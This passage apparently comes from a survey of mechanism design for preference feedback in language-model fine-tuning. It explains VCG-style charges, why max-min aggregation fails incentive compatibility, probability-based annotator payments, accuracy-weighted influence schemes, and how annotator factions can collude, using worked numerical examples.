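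Sun and colleagues, who showed that groups can nearly always gain by lying when nobody charges them, propose a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, a payment scheme from auction theory. Each group reports a reward model and a headcount, and then pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. Let $S_{-k}(\pi)$ be the total value of policy $\pi$ to everyone outside group $k$, according to their reports, minus the drift penalty. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy trained on all the reports, group $k$ pays

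$$p_k = \max_\pi S_{-k}(\pi) - S_{-k}(\hat\pi)$$

The first term is what the others could have had without group $k$, and the second is what they actually get.

Suppose the running example has 55 people in the larger group and 45 in the smaller, and ignore the drift penalty. If both groups report honestly, C wins with a total value of 60, against 55 for A and 45 for B. Without the larger group, B would have won. The smaller group values B at 45 and C at 27, so the larger group pays the difference of 18. It values C at 33, which leaves it a net gain of 15. By the same calculation, the smaller group pays 22 for a response it values at 27.

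A group's report can change which response wins, but not the price of each response:

| Response | Larger group: value | Charge | Net | Smaller group: value | Charge | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 55 | −10 |
| C | 33 | 18 | 15 | 27 | 22 | 5 |

The larger group can still force A by understating the value of C or by claiming at least 68 members. Either way it pays 45 for a value of 55 and nets 10, less than the 15 it gets by reporting honestly. Its net gain from any response is that response's total value to both groups minus 45, so it wants the response with the highest total. The developer wants the same response, and the group can get it by reporting honestly.

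The drift penalty doesn't change this conclusion. With the penalty used in earlier examples, reporting C as worthless raises the larger group's value from 37.6 to 48.4 but lowers its net gain from 16.6 to 10.6.

The charge also avoids max-min's zero-point problem. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards changes both terms of the formula equally, so nobody's payment changes.

Sun and colleagues prove that, under the KL penalty, any other payment rule that makes honesty a group's best strategy differs from this one only by an amount that the group's own report cannot affect. A developer could refund some of the money, for example, but would have to calculate each group's refund from the other groups' reports.

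The guarantee assumes that groups don't care what other groups pay. A group that wants to hurt a rival can raise the rival's charge without raising its own. If the smaller group claims 82 members instead of 45, C still wins and the smaller group still pays 22, but the larger group's charge rises from 18 to about 33, which is almost as much as C is worth to it.

### Tests with simulated groups

Sun and colleagues tested the charge on two tasks with Llama-2 7B, an older and fairly small model. In the first task, one group valued harmless answers and the other valued humour. In the second, the groups valued different qualities in summaries of Reddit posts. The groups were only reward models with invented headcounts, in ratios of 3:7, 5:5 and 7:3.

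One group either overstated its size or exaggerated its opposition to the other group by subtracting some of the other group's reward from its own report. Both lies raised the value the group got from the model. Once the researchers subtracted the charges, neither lie left the group better off than honest reporting in any of the settings.

The researchers trained each model on a single reward model, combined these models into a finite set of blends, and picked the best blend according to the reports, instead of training a new model for each set of reports. A lie therefore had an effect only if it was large enough to change which blend was picked.

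A further simulation shows this with three groups, which valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The table gives the results when the first group overstated its size.

| Claimed size | Value, true sizes 3, 2, 1 | Net | Value, true sizes 4, 5, 3 | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.66 | 0.57 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 times | 3.00 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| 2 times | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.54 | −1.83 |
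| 3 times | 3.00 | 0.50 | 4.00 | −2.51 |

Large lies can greatly reduce a group's net gain, but small ones barely change it. In another simulation, with five artificial groups and ten possible responses, one group slightly overstated its favourite response and understated its least favourite. The smallest lie raised the group's value by about 0.0011 on average and lowered its net gain by only 0.00001. Lies this small do little damage, but the group would have gained from this one if it had cared about charges just 1% less than the theory assumes. That could easily happen if the people who write a department's report don't pay the charges from their own budget.

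### Noisy estimates and extra training runs

Developers never know a group's rewards exactly. If the estimated rewards are all within $\varepsilon$ of the reported ones, Sun and colleagues prove that a group of $w$ members can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ by misreporting its rewards. For the larger group in the running example, an error of 0.02 limits the gain to 2.2. With an error of 0.14, the limit exceeds 15, which is the group's net gain from reporting honestly, so the guarantee is of little use.

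That result assumes reported reward models, but annotators usually supply comparisons. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, calculate the payments from pairwise choices, though they study households that shift their electricity use, not language models. The planner chooses the most informative comparisons, estimates each household's costs from its answers, and computes the payments from those estimates. With $d$ features and $K$ comparisons per household, the most a household can gain by lying is roughly proportional to $d/\sqrt{K}$, so halving that limit takes four times as many comparisons.

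To convert choices into money, Landolt and colleagues make the strong assumption that the planner knows how consistently each household's choices follow its costs. Without this knowledge, the planner could mistake consistent choices for high costs and calculate the wrong payments.

Charging groups of annotators is also expensive in computing time. To find out what the others would have had without a given group, the developer has to train a model without it. Twenty groups would need 20 extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

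- The developer can compare the final model with checkpoints saved during the main training run. This needs no extra training, but a group's report affects the checkpoints, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to be best.
- The developer can train a model without the group but stop early. This preserves the guarantee, but the final model may suit the other groups better than the unfinished one does, in which case the developer has to pay the group.

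### Why the charge fails under max-min

Under averaging, the developer's objective is a group's own value plus everyone else's, so a charge based on everyone else's value makes the group want what the developer wants. Neither the minimum of several utilities nor the Nash product can be split into a sum like this.

Suppose a developer used the same charge under max-min with groups of 99 people and 1 person. If the 99 are honest, the policy gives C, which is worth 59.4 to them, and they pay 0.4. If they report a value of 0.41 for C, the policy mixes in some A, which raises the value they get to 65.7 and their charge to only 0.5. The charge measures the harm to one person on the same scale as the gain to 99, while max-min protects that person regardless of group size.

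A different payment might still work. The general test is a condition called cycle monotonicity. Hold the other groups' reports fixed, and let $\pi_t$ be the policy that results when a group reports preferences $t$. Let $V_t(\pi)$ be the value of a policy to a group whose true preferences are $t$. Then for every list of possible preferences $t_1, \dots, t_m$, with $t_{m+1} = t_1$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big[ V_{t_{j+1}}(\pi_{t_{j+1}}) - V_{t_{j+1}}(\pi_{t_j}) \big] \ge 0$$

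Each term is what a group gains, before charges, by reporting its true preferences instead of the previous ones on the list. The charges cancel around the loop, so if the sum is negative, no charges can make honest reporting best for every group on the list. Rochet proved the condition is also sufficient. Sun and colleagues describe the condition as complex to check and leave max-min and other general objectives for future work.

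The running example shows that max-min fails the test. If the smaller group values C at 0.6, max-min chooses C every time. If the group values C at 0.8, it looks better served, so max-min chooses C 83% of the time and A 17%. The table gives the value per member, before charges.

| True value of C | Report 0.6 | Report 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.667 |

To keep a group that values C at 0.8 honest, the developer has to charge at least 0.133 more for a report of 0.6 than for a report of 0.8. But if the difference is more than 0.1, a group that values C at 0.6 will lie, so no set of charges keeps both groups honest.

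Max-min gives a group less of something when the group values it more. The drift penalty doesn't remove this problem. With the penalty used earlier, C's share of the answers falls from 83% to 71% as the smaller group's value for C rises from 0.8 to 1. This reversal doesn't occur with the Nash product in the running example, so a workable payment may exist for it, but one example isn't enough to prove that.

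### Annotators who report probabilities

Park and colleagues apply the same idea to individual annotators who report a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. Letting annotators express degrees of preference makes lying easier under some rules. In one example, the rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescales these minimums to sum to one. One annotator wants the first answer to have a probability of 0.6, and everyone else wants 0.2. If they all report honestly, the first answer gets 1/3. If the annotator who wants 0.6 reports 13/15 instead, it gets 0.6.

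Their remedy assumes that an annotator's dissatisfaction is the distance $d$ between their true opinion and the combined one. The developer chooses the combined opinion $\hat p$ that minimizes the total distance to the reported opinions $P_j$, and charges annotator $i$

$$c_i = \sum_{j \ne i} d(P_j, \hat p) - \min_p \sum_{j \ne i} d(P_j, p)$$

Suppose three annotators have opinions of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and distance is the squared difference. The combined opinion is the average, 0.33. If the first annotator reports 1 instead of 0.6, the average moves to 0.47 and that annotator's dissatisfaction falls from 0.071 to 0.018. But the charge rises by more, from 0.036 to 0.142, so lying leaves the annotator worse off.

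Park and colleagues prove that honesty is always the best strategy under this charge and that the result maximizes total welfare. By changing the definition of distance, they extend the proof to a whole family of rules, some of which come close to the minimum rule in their example. This is consistent with the failure of max-min because they choose the distance so that each rule minimizes a sum of dissatisfactions. The proof applies only if annotators measure their dissatisfaction in that way, and a developer can't choose what annotators care about.

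### Paying with influence instead of money

Another option is to give accurate annotators more weight, as Hao and Duan do for traffic reports. Their earlier paper, *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), applies the method to labelers who report how likely one response is to be preferred. After each round, the developer releases the model and learns from customers which response was better. A labeler's weight then changes to

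$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\Big(1 - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (\hat P_{ij} - o_j)^2\Big)$$

Here $\hat P_{ij}$ is the labeler's report on prompt $j$, $o_j$ is 1 or 0 depending on the outcome, $m$ is the number of prompts and $\alpha$ is a step size. Labelers who believe the probability is 0.6 expect a squared error of 0.24 if they report it honestly and 0.40 if they report 1, so exaggerating lowers their expected weight.

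This depends on the choice of formula. In their 2026 traffic paper, Hao and Duan give an example of a rule with fixed bands, which assigns a weight of 1 to an error of at most 0.2, 0.5 to an error of up to 0.5, and 0 to anything larger. A worker who puts the probability at 0.6 can then double their expected weight, from 0.3 to 0.6, by reporting 0.8. Hao and Duan also prove that workers can manipulate two common methods of adjusting weights. One is expectation-maximization, under which workers can look reliable by siding with the majority.

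The developer's total regret over $T$ rounds is provably at most $3\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$ for $N$ labelers. With 100 labelers and weekly rounds, this bound is still 0.46 per round after about two years, when the largest possible error is 1. The actual regret may be much lower. In the 2024 simulations, which used artificial preferences and outcomes, labelers' weights came to match their accuracy and the average regret fell towards zero, but it did not under averaging or the median.

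Both papers assume that labelers want weight for its own sake, but a faction wants it in order to influence the reward model. Its members could answer honestly on most prompts and lie only about cars. With 100 labelers, 100 rounds and 50 prompts per round, the step size is about 0.2, so a lie on one prompt reduces a member's weight by at most 0.4%.

The method also needs an outcome to check against, and Hao and Duan acknowledge in the later paper that ordinary crowd work lacks one. If the developer used customers' choices as that outcome, labelers would earn weight by predicting what most customers like, and a minority that reported its own views would lose influence.

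*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points to older methods, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that pay people for honest subjective answers when nobody can check them. Some of these methods pay people when their answers match those of others, so an organized faction could collect the payments by agreeing on its answers in advance.

### Who can be charged

Hao and Duan object that monetary schemes involve complicated billing. A more basic problem is that volunteers and members of the public can leave instead of paying. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could tax annotators or AI companies could use negative payments. A developer could also pay each annotator a flat fee and deduct the charge from it. The fee doesn't affect the incentive to be honest, but it has to cover the largest possible charge, and it gives people another reason to open duplicate accounts. Billing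 is most realistic for hospitals or company departments that already share the cost of a model.

Charges also favour groups that can easily afford them. Sun and colleagues define a group's utility as its value minus its payment, so a unit of money counts the same for every group. Suppose the smaller group in the running example is rich and minds each unit of payment half as much. Buying B then gives it a net gain of 17.5, compared with 16 for C, so it claims 83 members and gets B. The larger group's utility falls from 15 to 0. The rich group pays 55 for B, but the money goes to the developer, and any refund to the larger group would have to follow the restriction described earlier. Selling influence over the political answers of a model that serves the public would be hard to defend even if everyone reported honestly.

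Collusion is the most serious weakness for a developer worried about factions. The guarantee covers only one participant's lie at a time, so it matters whether the developer bills a faction as a unit or its members separately. The next table shows both cases for the larger group.

| Larger group billed as | Report on C | Winner | Value | Total charge | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 0.6 (honest) | C | 33 | 18 | 15 |
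| One group | 0.4 | A | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| 55 individuals | 0.6 (honest) | C | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| 55 individuals | 0.4 | A | 55 | 0 | 55 |

When the developer bills people individually, nobody owes anything, because removing any one person would leave the winner unchanged. The members can exaggerate together and get A for free. They don't need to enforce the agreement, because a member who broke it would gain nothing. A faction billed as one group can get some of the same benefit by splitting in two. If the larger group registers as two groups of 28 and 27 and both report honestly, its total charge falls from 18 to 3. To prevent this, the developer has to know who is acting together before calculating the bills, which is feasible for a handful of institutions under contract but not for an open pool of annotators.
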